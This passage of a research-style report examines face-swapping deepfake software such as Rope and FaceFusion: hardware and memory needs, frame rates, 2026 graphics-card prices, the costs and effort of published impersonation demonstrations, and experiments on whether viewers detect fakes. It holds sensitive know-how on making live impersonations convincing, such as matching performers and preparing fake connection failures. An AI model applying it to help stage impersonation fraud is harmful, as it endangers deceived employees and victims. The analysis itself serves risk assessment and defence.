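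Frame rate also differs from delay. With five frames in progress and 61 finished every second, each frame spends about 5/61 of a second, or 82 milliseconds, in the program. With GFPGAN, the delay is about 173 milliseconds. During a call, this adds to the network delay, and the lips lag behind the voice unless the user delays the sound too. Hillobar timed only the rendering of a recorded file, so these are rough estimates for live use.

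### What fills the memory

The program has to load the weights of every model in use. A model with 100 million weights takes 400 MB at four bytes per weight, or 200 MB at two. *Migrating Face Swap to Mobile Devices* (2022) lists files totalling 901 MB for FaceShifter, an older swapper. The full set of models for FaceFusion Mobile, an Android version of FaceFusion, takes 604 MB at two bytes per weight and about 360 MB in a more compressed form. The weights alone would therefore fit on a 4 GB card.

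A model's intermediate results take up more memory as the picture gets larger. If one layer produces 64 grids of features, each 128 × 128 numbers, the results take up about 4 MB at four bytes per number. The same layer working at 512 × 512 would need 67 MB, and several layers' results may be in memory together. This is one reason restorers, which usually work at 512 pixels, add so much to the load.

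Each additional thread uses more memory, because every frame in progress needs its own intermediate results. In *Rope Space_Worm*, the notes for an August 2023 release, Hillobar estimated that 24 GB was enough for about nine threads with GFPGAN on, and more without it. At that rate, about 2.7 GB per thread, an 8 GB card would hold three threads and a 6 GB card two. This estimate is rough because threads may share some of the memory. Running fewer threads usually slows the swap rather than making it fail.

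In that version, Rope also kept memory it no longer needed after the user reduced the number of threads, and freed it only when the program was restarted. A December 2023 update added a button to clear all the models from VRAM. A memory reading taken while Rope is running can therefore be higher than the current job requires.

FaceFusion's *FAQ* gives 8 GB of VRAM as "the bare minimum" and says 12 GB or more should work fine. These figures are recommendations rather than measurements, and some people install the program on less. Pinokio, a service that installs AI programs automatically, lists the hardware behind 82 installations up to May 2026 in *FaceFusion 3.5.4 checkpoints*. Of the 69 with a VRAM figure, 28% had 8 GB, the most common amount, and 17% had 4 GB. One computer had a GeForce GT 710 with 2 GB. The list doesn't record how fast the program ran or whether it ran well enough to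 be useful. A 2024 version of FaceFusion on GitHub had a setting that reduced VRAM use at the expense of speed, which may explain how some of these users ran it with less than 8 GB.

The closest available memory figure for an older one-photo model comes from a user's complaint. In *Low FPS with 3070M*, Ganesh2556 (2023) reported running SimSwap in DOT, a live-swapping program, on a laptop RTX 3070 and getting 4.7 frames a second with 30% of the GPU memory in use. That would be about 2.4 GB if the laptop had the usual 8 GB. One of DOT's contributors replied that they had deliberately kept memory use low, and reported more than 10 frames a second on an RTX 3060, normally a slower chip. The two reports are unverified and differ widely, so they are weak evidence about speed, but they suggest that spare memory doesn't make a swap fast.

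Diffusion swappers need far more memory. Shchekotov and colleagues measured peaks of 27 GB for ALADDIN and 34 GB for APPLE, the two diffusion models they timed at 512 pixels on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Neither would fit on Hillobar's 24 GB card without changes.

### Why training takes so much more

A program running a model can discard each layer's results once the next layers have used them. Training has to keep most of them, because the computer then works backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each weight. It also stores that adjustment and, with the most common method, two running averages for every weight. This raises the memory needed for the model with 100 million weights from 400 MB to about 1.6 GB, before counting intermediate results. Training a face-swapper takes more memory still, because it usually processes a batch of pictures at once and needs other networks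 to evaluate its output.

*Realistic and Efficient Face Swapping* (2024) reports that its diffusion-based face swapper took 18 GPU-days to train and takes 4.7 seconds to make one picture. At that speed, 18 GPU-days would be enough to make about 330,000 swaps.

Users of the older programs had to train their own models, a step that users of inswapper_128 skip. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that DeepFaceLab takes more than six hours to train for each pair of people, and that a custom model for DeepFaceLive needs at least 5,000 images of the person to be impersonated. Packt's *Technical requirements*, part of a guide to the older Faceswap program, recommends at least 4 GB of VRAM and warns that training without a GPU is likely to take months.

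### Does Rope run well on older machines?

Kesavarajah and colleagues wrote that Rope uses memory so efficiently that it runs "easily and quickly even on older machines", which makes it attractive to criminals with cheap hardware, but they published no memory measurement. Rope's own benchmark can't support the claim either, because it was run on an RTX 3090 Ti, a card at the top of its generation. NVIDIA's *Only on GeForce RTX* lists 10,752 processing cores for that card, against 3,584 for a desktop RTX 3060.

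They timed Rope on a laptop with an RTX 3060, 6 GB of VRAM and 16 GB of RAM. A four-second clip took 18 seconds with no restorer, 38.2 with GFPGAN and 60.7 with the slowest restorer tested. Relative to clip length, the first two results are both about 11 times slower than Hillobar's. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the clips and settings may have differed and start-up time would make up a large share of the total for such a short clip.

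Rope sometimes froze or stuttered with the heavier restorers, which Kesavarajah and colleagues blamed on the GPU's 6 GB of VRAM. This is plausible, because when a job doesn't fit in VRAM, the program may stop with an error, or the graphics driver may move some of the data into the computer's ordinary memory, which the GPU can reach only over a much slower connection.

The project became workable with Rope-Next, which uses TensorRT, Nvidia software that reorganises a model's calculations to suit a particular card. The same clip took 7.1 seconds without a restorer and 12.8 with GFPGAN, and the time with the slowest restorer dropped from 60.7 seconds to 13.3. The published measurements include no Rope-Next time for CodeFormer. Even the fastest run took longer than the clip's running time, so it doesn't show that the laptop could have handled a live call.

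Slow processing is often good enough for recorded video, though. At the original Rope's speed with GFPGAN, a one-minute video would take just under ten minutes on that laptop. The 70-minute demonstration in the next section also used an ordinary graphics card from 2020. I would therefore keep only the weaker claim that a mid-range gaming computer several years old can make a pre-rendered swap, with some waiting and a few crashes.

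Face swapping is slow without a GPU. Roop's developer warned on GitHub that the basic installation, which had no acceleration, would be "quite slow". If a processor manages one frame a second, a minute of video at 25 frames a second takes 25 minutes to process, which is still practical for someone willing to wait. *On Face Segmentation, Face Swapping, and Face Perception* (2017) reports that an early academic system ran at 0.8 frames a second on a processor alone and 1.3 with a high-end GPU. That system's method was quite different from Rope's, so its small gain from the GPU doesn't apply to Rope.

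### Live speed on other hardware

On GitHub, iperov listed DeepFaceLive's minimum requirements as any DirectX 12-compatible graphics card and 4 GB of RAM, but recommended an RTX 2070 or better. The minimum is enough to start the program, but the recommended card is closer to what a convincing live call would need.

VerSprite's *Real-Time Deepfake Face Swapping for Security Training* gives frame rates for Deep-Live-Cam on a laptop RTX 4080 with 12 GB of VRAM. The security firm got about 15 frames a second from the swap alone and no more than 5 with the face restorer GFPGAN, which it considered too choppy for a demonstration. After its engineers reworked the program, the same laptop reached 27 frames a second, or 20 with a restorer. The GPU model alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a live swap will work.

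In the most recent comparison, *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran several swappers on one RTX 4090. InSwapper reached 28.6 frames a second with a delay of 0.05 seconds. Rope reached 61 frames a second on an older card, probably in part because it used five threads. DreamID-V, a video version of DreamID, ran at 1.8 frames a second and took 45 seconds for each run.

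The diffusion model StreamingSwap reached 21.2 frames a second on a continuous video stream. It adapts DreamID-V to redraw only the area around the face and cuts the number of denoising steps from 25 to 4, which raised the speed from 6.7 to 30.3 frames a second before streaming. Streaming is slower because the model has to reprocess some earlier frames to keep the video steady. Training took four H100s, but the trained model can run on one consumer card.

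The remaining problem is delay. StreamingSwap processes frames in batches, and each batch takes 1.8 seconds, which would make live conversation awkward. A variant with smaller batches cut this to 0.59 seconds at 19.3 frames a second, but followed the performer's head movements less accurately. StreamingSwap also scored lower than InSwapper on identity similarity (0.58 against 0.74), but did better on pose, expression and lighting. For live impersonation on a home computer, the older kind of model is still faster, but diffusion is now a plausible option.

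A phone can now make a short pre-rendered face swap without a computer. FaceFusion Mobile takes 75 milliseconds per 720p frame on a Galaxy S25 Ultra, or about 13 frames a second, using the phone's AI chip, and about 325 milliseconds with that chip switched off. In 2022, the fastest phone in *Migrating Face Swap to Mobile Devices* took 135 milliseconds to run a lightweight swapping model, not counting the other steps.

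### What the hardware costs in 2026

Graphics cards have become much more expensive in 2026. The table combines launch prices from Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) with median US prices for August from Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026), rounded to the nearest $5.

| Card | VRAM | Launch price | Median, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
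| RTX 5050 | 8 GB | $249 | $315 |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $470 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $379 | $530 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $805 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $900 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $1,100 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,500 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $4,700 |

TechSpot (2026) found that the US price of the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti rose from $400 in November 2025 to $570 by the middle of 2026, and attributed the increase to rising memory prices. By August, the median price of the 16 GB version was $275 higher than that of the 8 GB version.

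The timings above come from older cards, so what each of these cards could do is partly guesswork. The cheapest, at $315, meets FaceFusion's minimum and should be ample for pre-rendered swaps. The 12 and 16 GB cards leave room for restorers and more threads, and are a safer choice for live use. Shchekotov and colleagues measured two memory peaks for diffusion, the lower of which was 27 GB. Only the RTX 5090 has more memory than that, and it falls short of the higher peak. Many people would pay nothing extra because they already own a gaming computer. The most common card in Pinokio's list was an RTX 3060.

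Users can rent a GPU in a data centre instead of buying one. If a GPU as fast as Hillobar's cost $2 an hour to rent, a minute of video at 512 pixels, the slowest setting in the benchmark, would take 2 minutes 40 seconds to process and cost about 9 cents. At $10 an hour it would still cost less than 50 cents, so the rental price hardly matters for a short recording. The price of an RTX 5060 would cover 235 hours of rental at $2 an hour.

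Set-up time is a bigger problem. Kesavarajah and colleagues rented a more powerful machine from Amazon when their laptop struggled, but gave up on it, partly because Rope was awkward to install on Linux. A rented GPU is also less suitable for live calls, because every frame has to travel to the data centre and back before the other person sees it.

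## Demonstrations of what an impersonation costs in money, time and skill

Besides a graphics card, an impersonator has to find suitable footage and a voice, learn the software and give a believable performance. A few researchers and security companies have tried impersonating someone this way and published accounts of what it took.

### A recorded video for C$153.61

Kesavarajah and colleagues gave the most detailed account of the money. In late 2024 the five of them made their mock scam video of Claudiu Popa, the company head who led and sponsored their project, so they had his consent. They listed these software costs in Canadian dollars:

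| Software | What it supplied | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Base video and most of the lip-syncing | C$135.87 | 88% |
| ElevenLabs | Cloned voice | C$17.74 | 12% |
| Rope | Face swap | C$0 | 0% |
| Total | | C$153.61 | |

The team spent all the money on the base video and the voice. The base video cost so much partly because Popa is bald. A face swap keeps the performer's hair, so the team used Runway to generate people who already resembled him. With a bald actor, they could have filmed the scene themselves and paid only for the voice. Both purchases were subscriptions, so a second video made soon afterwards would have cost little more.

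The total excludes the laptop, a rented Amazon server that the team abandoned, and the team's time. They tried four other video generators, which had faults such as deformed faces and poor mouth movements, and compared three voice-cloning services using the same ten minutes of speech from YouTube interviews. If each of the five team members had spent just ten hours on the project at C$20 an hour, their labour would have cost C$1,000, more than six times as much as the subscriptions.

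Kesavarajah and colleagues considered their video realistic, but nobody outside the project judged it. They wrote that neither people nor AI models can recognise deepfakes, without testing their own video on either. Their account is good evidence of what the software cost, but much weaker evidence that the video would have fooled anyone.

### The comparison with 2019

To show how far the price had fallen, Kesavarajah and colleagues compared their video with one the journalist Timothy B. Lee made in 2019. Lee spent US$552, which they converted to C$772, to put the face of Data, an android in *Star Trek*, on Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They wrote that their own video cost less than a third as much, but by their figures it cost about a fifth as much (153.61/772 = 0.20).

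Lee spent his money on computing. According to The Daily Dot (2019), he rented a machine with four data-centre GPUs and trained a model on it continuously for a week, which works out at about $3.30 an hour. He had first cut hours of footage down to nine minutes of Data and seven of Zuckerberg, then deleted poor pictures until he had 2,598 of one face and 2,224 of the other. The project took two weeks, and The Daily Dot described the result as far from convincing.

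Lee's total therefore covers a face swap with no cloned voice, while the later team's covers footage and a voice, because the swap itself was free. For the swap alone, Lee spent US$552, whereas the later method costs nothing extra for someone who already owns a gaming laptop. The fall in the total to a fifth understates how much cheaper face-swapping became once a one-photo model removed the week of training.

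The comparison of quality is less reliable, because Kesavarajah and colleagues were judging their own work against somebody else's first attempt. They thought their video looked better than Lee's, with a more realistic face. It was also more than four times as long.

### A made-up candidate in 70 minutes

A live swap doesn't need a video generator, because the impersonator performs in front of a webcam. In April 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that one of its researchers had made a live synthetic identity for job interviews in 70 minutes. The researcher had no experience of image manipulation and knew little about deepfakes. The computer was five years old, with an RTX 3070 graphics card (listed in the report as a GTX 3070) bought in late 2020. The researcher used free swapping tools and learned the method from an AI search engine.

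The slowest step was getting the picture into the video-calling software, not the swap itself. Someone who works for a security company is probably better than most people at getting unfamiliar software to run, even if they have never edited a picture.

The source faces were AI-generated pictures of people who don't exist, which makes the task much easier than impersonating a real person. An interviewer who has never met the candidate has nothing to compare the face with, so they wouldn't notice if the software slightly changed the width of the nose. The same error could give away someone pretending to be a colleague.

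The researcher's swap had visible flaws. Fast head movements and sudden changes of light disrupted the face, a hand passing in front of it broke the effect, and the lips lagged slightly behind the speech. A more convincing version took more time and a much more powerful GPU, but Unit 42 did not give the cost. Unit 42 published sample clips but did not report testing the fake candidate in an interview, although HR Dive, a trade publication, summarised the result as a candidate who "could pass for a real person on a video interview".

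### Two job offers for people who don't exist

Jake Moore did go through the interviews. He is a security adviser at the security software company ESET and used to work on cybercrime for the British police. He described the interviews in *Meta sees everything, Copy Fail, and a deepfake gets hired*, a 2026 episode of the Smashing Security podcast that ESET sponsored. When he had tried face-swapping a couple of years earlier, the results looked obviously fake.

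His first candidate was an invented man with an AI-generated face and Moore's own voice. A chief executive he knew permitted the test, but the interviewers didn't know about it. Moore had one interview with someone from HR and someone from IT, and a second, 45 minutes long, with two IT staff. The company offered him a job at £38,000 a year. He turned it down and told the chief executive, but asked him not to tell the interviewers.

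A colleague, unimpressed that Moore had changed only his face, challenged him to do it again as a woman, which meant also changing his voice, hair and build. This second candidate won a fixed-term marketing job at £30,000 after three rounds, according to HRD's interview with Moore, *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real*. The accounts mention no arrangement with this employer.

According to HRD, the software cost $50, all of it for the voice, since the face-swapping tool was free. Like the C$153.61, this figure excludes hardware. *Beating 261 competitors* (Sievers, 2026), a report on one of Moore's conference talks, describes a very powerful graphics card as the only significant investment.

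The accounts disagree about how long the candidates took to prepare. HRD says the first took a matter of hours, while Sievers says four months. Perhaps the face and documents took hours, and the rest, including a network of LinkedIn contacts and an AI assistant to suggest answers during the interviews, took months. For the second candidate, HRD and Sievers give four months, but Moore said five on the podcast. Moore tested the new voice repeatedly on colleagues because he could not hear what the interviewers would hear. He also prepared a fake connection failure in case the picture broke.

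Moore's interviewers were much better judges than the makers of a video, because they were doing their real jobs and didn't know they were part of a test. But they were choosing an employee, so the face was only one part of what they considered. AI had also written the candidate's CV and was suggesting answers to difficult questions. The candidate beat 261 other applicants, but only three of them on video, because the company interviewed just four people.

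Moore also said he "tried everywhere" as the woman and got a few interviews. He hasn't published the number of applications or said how many interviews went badly. The two offers show that a skilled and patient person can get through remote interviews with a swapped face, but not how often it would work.

### Impersonating real executives on live calls

Kesavarajah and colleagues thought that a small scam aimed at one person would take negligible money or skill. They expected impersonating a chief executive on a live video call to be "incredibly technically challenging" and to need significant spending on technology. Unit 42 and Moore didn't test this, because the faces they used belonged to no real person.

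JUMPSEC's *Project Havoc* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which staff at the British security consultancy impersonated the company's own executives, with their permission, on internal video calls. They used free programs, including Deep-Live-Cam and Rope's successor VisoMaster, on a mid-range to advanced gaming laptop. For each executive they needed about ten minutes of recorded speech and a few photographs, and they found plenty of public material.

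Some colleagues believed they were talking to the executive and agreed to do what they were asked. The executive's seniority helped, because employees tended not to question a senior person's direct request or expect much explanation. The impersonations failed with people who had known the executive closely for more than a year, because the personality and mannerisms were wrong. JUMPSEC's wording about the successful cases is unclear, but it seems to mean that those colleagues had known the executive for between a few months and a year.

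A swap keeps the performer's mannerisms, and voice conversion is similarly limited because it changes the sound of the voice but keeps the impersonator's timing. JUMPSEC's staff had to coach themselves in each executive's accent and intonation, which took more effort than they had expected. Like Moore, they couldn't hear the converted voice as they spoke. They also needed some experience of music or video production to keep the sound and picture in sync.

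The impersonator must already look roughly like the target. JUMPSEC found that head shape, facial structure and hair limited whom its testers could imitate. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), an experiment with live face swaps, researchers matched performers and source faces by gender and ethnic group because a mismatch in either was especially likely to break the swap. The limits JUMPSEC found contradict its own claim that the tools can believably clone "anyone" with a decent LinkedIn picture and ten minutes of audio.

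JUMPSEC's staff also had advantages that most criminals lack. They worked with the executives they were imitating, so they could study them in person and knew what they might plausibly ask for. Their calls were also internal, whereas an outsider would first have to get into the company's system or explain why the chief executive was calling from an unfamiliar account.

By mid-2026, Kesavarajah and colleagues' prediction had proved wrong about money but fairly accurate about difficulty. The software was free and ran on a gaming laptop. JUMPSEC reports that its tools went from 5–10 frames a second to about 30 in the first half of 2026, although Rope could already render recorded video faster than that in 2024 on a high-end card. Waving a hand across the face had spoiled the picture for Unit 42 fourteen months earlier, but JUMPSEC found that it no longer did. The remaining difficulty was mostly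 in the acting, which a faster GPU does not make easier.

### How often people fail

Published demonstrations nearly always succeed, which makes it hard to know how often attempts fail. If ten people tried to make a convincing swap and only the two who succeeded wrote about it, readers would see only successes. Palo Alto Networks, JUMPSEC and ESET all sell protection against attacks, so they benefit from alarming results and have little reason to publish failed attempts. To its credit, JUMPSEC described its failures, but it did not say how many calls it made or how many people it fooled.

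Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) counted the failures in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*. They recruited 39 people through a university mailing list, all with at least some coursework in computing or visual effects. Only three had tried to make a deepfake before, using phone apps. Participants had two hours to make a video of a member of the research team saying a sentence he had never said, using about three hours of footage of him and any tools they liked. In a second session, 29 of them tried again with a voice-cloning program and a lip-syncing program that the researchers had chosen, along with tutorials.

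| Result after two hours | Any tools (39 people) | Tools supplied (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video with fake voice | 9 (23%) | 17 (59%) |
| Fake video only | 6 (15%) | 0 |
| Fake voice only | 4 (10%) | 9 (31%) |
| Neither | 20 (51%) | 3 (10%) |

More than three-quarters of the participants failed to finish in the first session, even though a video counted as complete however bad it looked and researchers gave some guidance to people who had been stuck for more than ten minutes. About half of the requests for help were about code that wouldn't run, and only one in seven was about finding a tool. Practice and weaker participants dropping out, as well as the supplied tools, may have contributed to the better results in the second session.

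These rates don't carry over directly to Rope or VisoMaster, because most participants were animating or lip-syncing a face instead of swapping one, and the software has since become easier to install and use. The rates are still a reason to be cautious about Unit 42's 70 minutes, which came from one person. The average might have been very different if 38 others had tried the same thing.

Mehta and colleagues then showed the videos from the first session to five people aged 20 to 29, who knew that the videos might be real or fake. With the sound on, none of the videos convinced them that the man had really said the sentence. This test was harder to pass than Moore's interviews, because these viewers were looking for fakes. But the viewers seem to have watched only the participants' videos, so anyone who called everything fake would have got a perfect score. A fair test would mix in genuine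 videos, hide which were which, and count both missed fakes and false alarms. Kesavarajah and colleagues, Unit 42, JUMPSEC and Moore did not do this either.

The reviewers gave the second session a more mixed verdict. With the sound off, all five thought the videos looked realistic, probably because lip-syncing leaves most of the genuine footage untouched. But the cloned voice only vaguely resembled the man's, and on careful viewing it was slightly out of sync with his lips. By late 2024, Kesavarajah and colleagues were able to buy a voice for C$17.74 that they thought closely matched Popa's.

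## Experiments on whether viewers notice

In recent experiments that mixed genuine and fake videos, people's average scores have ranged from about 55% to 88%. In the best evidence on fakes like Rope's, scores were near the top of that range, but the participants knew they were looking for fakes.

### What a score of 50% means

In a test with 50 genuine videos and 50 fakes, someone who tosses a coin for each video will get about 50 right. Someone who always answers "real" will also get 50 right, because they get every genuine video right and every fake wrong. A person who scores 50% on this test is just as likely to say "fake" about a genuine video as about a fake one, so their answers don't help tell the two apart.

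This only works if the test is balanced. With 10 fakes in 100 videos, always answering "real" scores 90%. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates averaged 55% on 22 clips, including some with AI manipulations other than face-swapping. Because 12 of the clips were fake, always answering "fake" would also have scored 55%.

Most people lean towards one answer. To separate this bias from the ability to tell real from fake, researchers use two measures. If H is the share of fakes that viewers catch and F is the share of genuine videos they call fake (false alarms), then:

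sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means viewers are guessing, and a higher d′ means they are better at telling real from fake. A positive c means they lean towards answering "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "fake".

For example, Ann catches 84% of fakes but calls 50% of genuine videos fake, while Bob catches 50% of fakes and calls 16% of genuine videos fake. Both have a d′ of 1 and score 67% in a balanced test. But Ann's c is −0.5 because she tends to call videos fake, and Bob's is +0.5 because he tends to call them genuine.

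### The early experiments

Early experiments mostly found that people detect deepfakes poorly. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined the results of 56 papers, and the preprint was titled *As good as chance*. Detection also varies greatly with the quality of the fake, which a single average hides. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an experiment in which people caught 71% of low-quality deepfakes but only 24% of high-quality ones. It also cites a 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues, in which people accepted 60–75% of genuine videos as real and high-quality fakes at a similar rate, which amounts to guessing with a bias towards "real".

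Groh and colleagues compared people with a software detector in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021). Changes designed to disrupt how people process faces, such as turning the faces upside down, made people worse at spotting deepfakes but mostly didn't affect the software. People therefore seem to rely on an impression of the whole face as well as on small flaws.

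### Fakes made with Rope's swapping model

*What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what Rope produces. The researchers made face swaps in FaceFusion with inswapper_128, a face restorer and one photograph of each source face. The target videos showed American politicians and newscasters and were 11 or 23 seconds long. The team generated more than 1,000 fakes of various kinds and discarded any with obvious seams, flicker or other failures, much as a careful impersonator would.

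Eighty people took part in person, 31 with normal hearing and 49 deaf or hard of hearing. Each judged 15 genuine clips and 15 fakes, which included lip-syncs and fake voices as well as face swaps. The hearing participants scored 88%. They caught 87% of the fakes, called 11% of the genuine clips fake, and showed almost no bias toward either answer (d′ = 2.35, c = 0.04). The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants scored 76%, mainly because they called 30% of the genuine clips fake.

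Face swaps were the easiest kind of fake to spot, and participants caught 89% of them. Some of those clips also had a fake voice, which probably helped. Thirteen of the 20 face swaps with text-to-speech voices fooled no one, compared with 6 of the 20 that kept the original voice. Still, hearing participants caught 86% of the fakes in which only the picture had changed, so fake voices can't explain most of their success.

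Participants also explained each answer, often mentioning flaws expected from this kind of software, such as a face that looked "pasted on" or a spot that flickered. When they mentioned blending edges, they classified fake clips correctly 98% of the time but genuine clips only 36% of the time. They mentioned edges much less often in genuine clips, so about nine in ten "fake" verdicts that mentioned edges were correct.

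These results are good evidence that an attentive viewer can often spot an unedited inswapper_128 face swap. But the test conditions made the swaps easier to spot. Participants could replay clips as often as they liked, and the face filled a sharp picture 512 pixels square. Nobody had corrected the swaps by hand with tools like Rope's frame markers and masks, which a skilled editor might have used to remove some of the flaws.

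### Phone footage and older collections

Other recent experiments found lower scores. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, asked volunteers to film themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee, then used five publicly available models to swap their faces. A hundred people recruited online judged 60 videos each and scored 78%. Another hundred scored 74% on videos from DF40, a standard collection based on YouTube footage; the sample included ten kinds of fake. So poor footage doesn't necessarily make a fake harder to spot, although the two groups saw different fakes as well as different footage.

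In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues tested 110 people on 40 videos from each of two older collections, FakeAVCeleb and DFDC. Some of the FakeAVCeleb fakes changed only the sound. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged a small number of deepfakes and genuine videos. The table compares these results with the two described earlier, using the first-viewing scores for Hashmi and colleagues.

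| Experiment | People | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Genuine videos called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasternak and colleagues, hearing | 31 | 88% | 87% | 11% |
| Pasternak and colleagues, deaf or hard of hearing | 49 | 76% | 83% | 30% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | 76% | 72% | 21% |
| Hashmi and colleagues, FakeAVCeleb | 110 | 63% | 51% | 24% |
| Hashmi and colleagues, DFDC | 110 | 60% | 47% | 28% |
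| *Reality Perception Gap*, undergraduates | 212 | 55% | 46% | 34% |

In the last four rows, people missed fakes more often than they raised false alarms, so they leaned towards answering "real". It's hard to say why the scores differ so much. The fakes came from different tools, and the studies were run differently. Pasternak and colleagues had a researcher in the room and required participants to explain every answer in detail. Hashmi and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers may have paid less attention.

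Viewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Hashmi and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at about 77%, roughly 12 points above their accuracy. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people were just as confident about deepfakes as about genuine videos, though they judged deepfakes less accurately. In Postiglione and colleagues' experiments, 17–19% of individual judgements were both confident and badly wrong. Pasternak and colleagues' hearing participants were the exception, since only 7% of their confident answers were wrong.

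### Viewers who are not told to look

Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) used conditions closer to ordinary viewing in *Is Seeing Believing?*. In September 2023, they showed 365 American adults one of four versions of a seven-minute educational video about viruses, and only afterwards asked whether it had been digitally altered. Of those who saw a synthetic face with the original voice, 42% said yes, compared with 14% of those who saw the genuine video. Adding a synthetic voice raised the figure to 54%.

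The question may have made people suspicious, so perhaps fewer had noticed anything while watching. The fake was also crude by current standards, an animated portrait 256 pixels square pasted into the footage. This is face reenactment rather than an ordinary face swap.

Noticing something odd didn't make viewers reject the message. The version with a synthetic face and voice scored 5.6 out of 7 for credibility, against 6.2 for the genuine one. A fraud victim might likewise find a video strange and still believe its message.

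Viewers noticed even less in a British experiment, where people who saw only genuine videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people who saw a deepfake among genuine ones (Hedrih, 2024, *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*).

### Faces the viewer knows

Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, tested whether a fake of someone familiar is easier to spot. The 24 participants, who didn't know that the experiment was about deepfakes, watched 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds each, from the Celeb-DF collection of celebrity face swaps and from YouTube. After each clip, they answered whether the speaker was a particular person, such as Barack Obama.

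| Person shown | Fakes accepted | Genuine clips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar celebrity | 32% | 10% |
| Person introduced just beforehand | 20% | 28% |

Arisoy and colleagues concluded that familiarity offered no protection, but their figures support a slightly different reading. By the formulas above, d′ was about 1.8 for familiar celebrities and 1.4 for people introduced just beforehand, so participants were better at telling real from fake when they knew the face. But they were also much readier to accept a familiar face as real (c was +0.4, against −0.1 for the people just introduced), and this bias outweighed the improvement.

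The question participants were asked makes this result less certain. Someone who recognised a deepfake of Obama might still have answered that it showed Obama, and someone who rejected a genuine clip of a person they barely knew may have forgotten the face. Natural lookalikes, which the experiment also tested, fooled participants only 8% of the time, so a swapped face is evidently a much better disguise than a chance resemblance. Participants rejected only 46% of the YouTube deepfakes that the researchers had collected themselves.

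Clips of a celebrity are also a poor test of whether people would notice a faked colleague, because many people know how their manager pauses before answering a question and few know this about Tom Cruise. In JUMPSEC's calls, people who had known the executive closely for over a year recognized the impersonation because of the mannerisms, which silent 13-second clips barely show.

The voice also affects whether people notice a deepfake. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, people correctly identified 83% of one set of deepfakes when an actor supplied the voice, but 72% when the voice came from text-to-speech software. An impersonator with a good cloned voice may therefore go undetected with a less convincing face.

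### Training, warnings and payment

Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after every video, then showed them the same videos again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on FakeAVCeleb and from 60% to 68% on DFDC, nearly all of it from catching more fakes. On the FakeAVCeleb averages, d′ rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 and c fell from 0.3 to 0.2, so people became better at telling real videos from fakes and less inclined to answer "real".

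This is a small gain for people who had already seen the answers. Some of it may come from remembering particular videos, which would not help with new ones. Participants also changed 18% of their correct FakeAVCeleb answers to wrong ones.

Somoray, Miller and Holmes's review of earlier experiments, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (2025), found mixed results from other attempts at training. Media-literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in an early experiment with 94 people, but the test had 25 fakes and only four genuine videos. Someone who called everything fake would have scored 86%, so the training may simply have made people more suspicious.

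Warnings don't seem to help people see flaws for themselves. In the British experiment, only 21.6% of people correctly identified the deepfake among five videos after a warning. The paper on it, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, concludes that a warning label works only if viewers trust whoever issued it. Köbis and colleagues found that neither a message about the dangers of deepfakes nor payment for correct answers improved accuracy.

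Technical expertise may not help much either. In *Reality Perception Gap*, 13 AI specialists scored 52%, slightly below the undergraduates, and caught only a third of the fakes. The sample is too small to show that specialists are worse, but they had no large advantage on those clips.

Asking several people helped far more than any of these measures. When Postiglione and colleagues combined the ratings for each video, typically from about six people, accuracy rose from 78% to 93% on the home videos and from 74% to 89% on DF40. Confident mistakes fell to 1–2%. The combined score gave more weight to people who had done well on other videos, which an office would find hard to copy. But if the video is a recording, an office could fairly easily ask a few colleagues to look at it independently.

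### How the laboratory differs from a real fraud

Most participants know that some of the videos are fake, and usually about half are. Calls outside experiments are nearly all genuine, which makes a verdict of "fake" much less reliable. Suppose one call in 100 is fake and an employee does as well as the hearing participants in Pasternak and colleagues' study. In 10,000 calls, the employee would catch 87 of the 100 fakes but also accuse about 1,100 genuine callers. Only 7% of the accusations would be right. Employees would soon stop accusing callers, and then they would miss more fakes.

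Lower picture quality also tends to make a fake harder to notice. Compression by video services removes fine detail, and a small call window can hide the soft skin and faint seams that people noticed in the laboratory. A fraud victim may be in a hurry or reluctant to question a senior person, and can't replay a live call before answering.

On the other hand, victims often have information that participants lack. They may know the person's voice and habits, and whether a request makes sense. They can ask a question only the real person could answer, or hang up and call the person on a known number. None of these checks depends on spotting a flaw in the face, so laboratory scores may understate how well an alert colleague would detect an impersonation.

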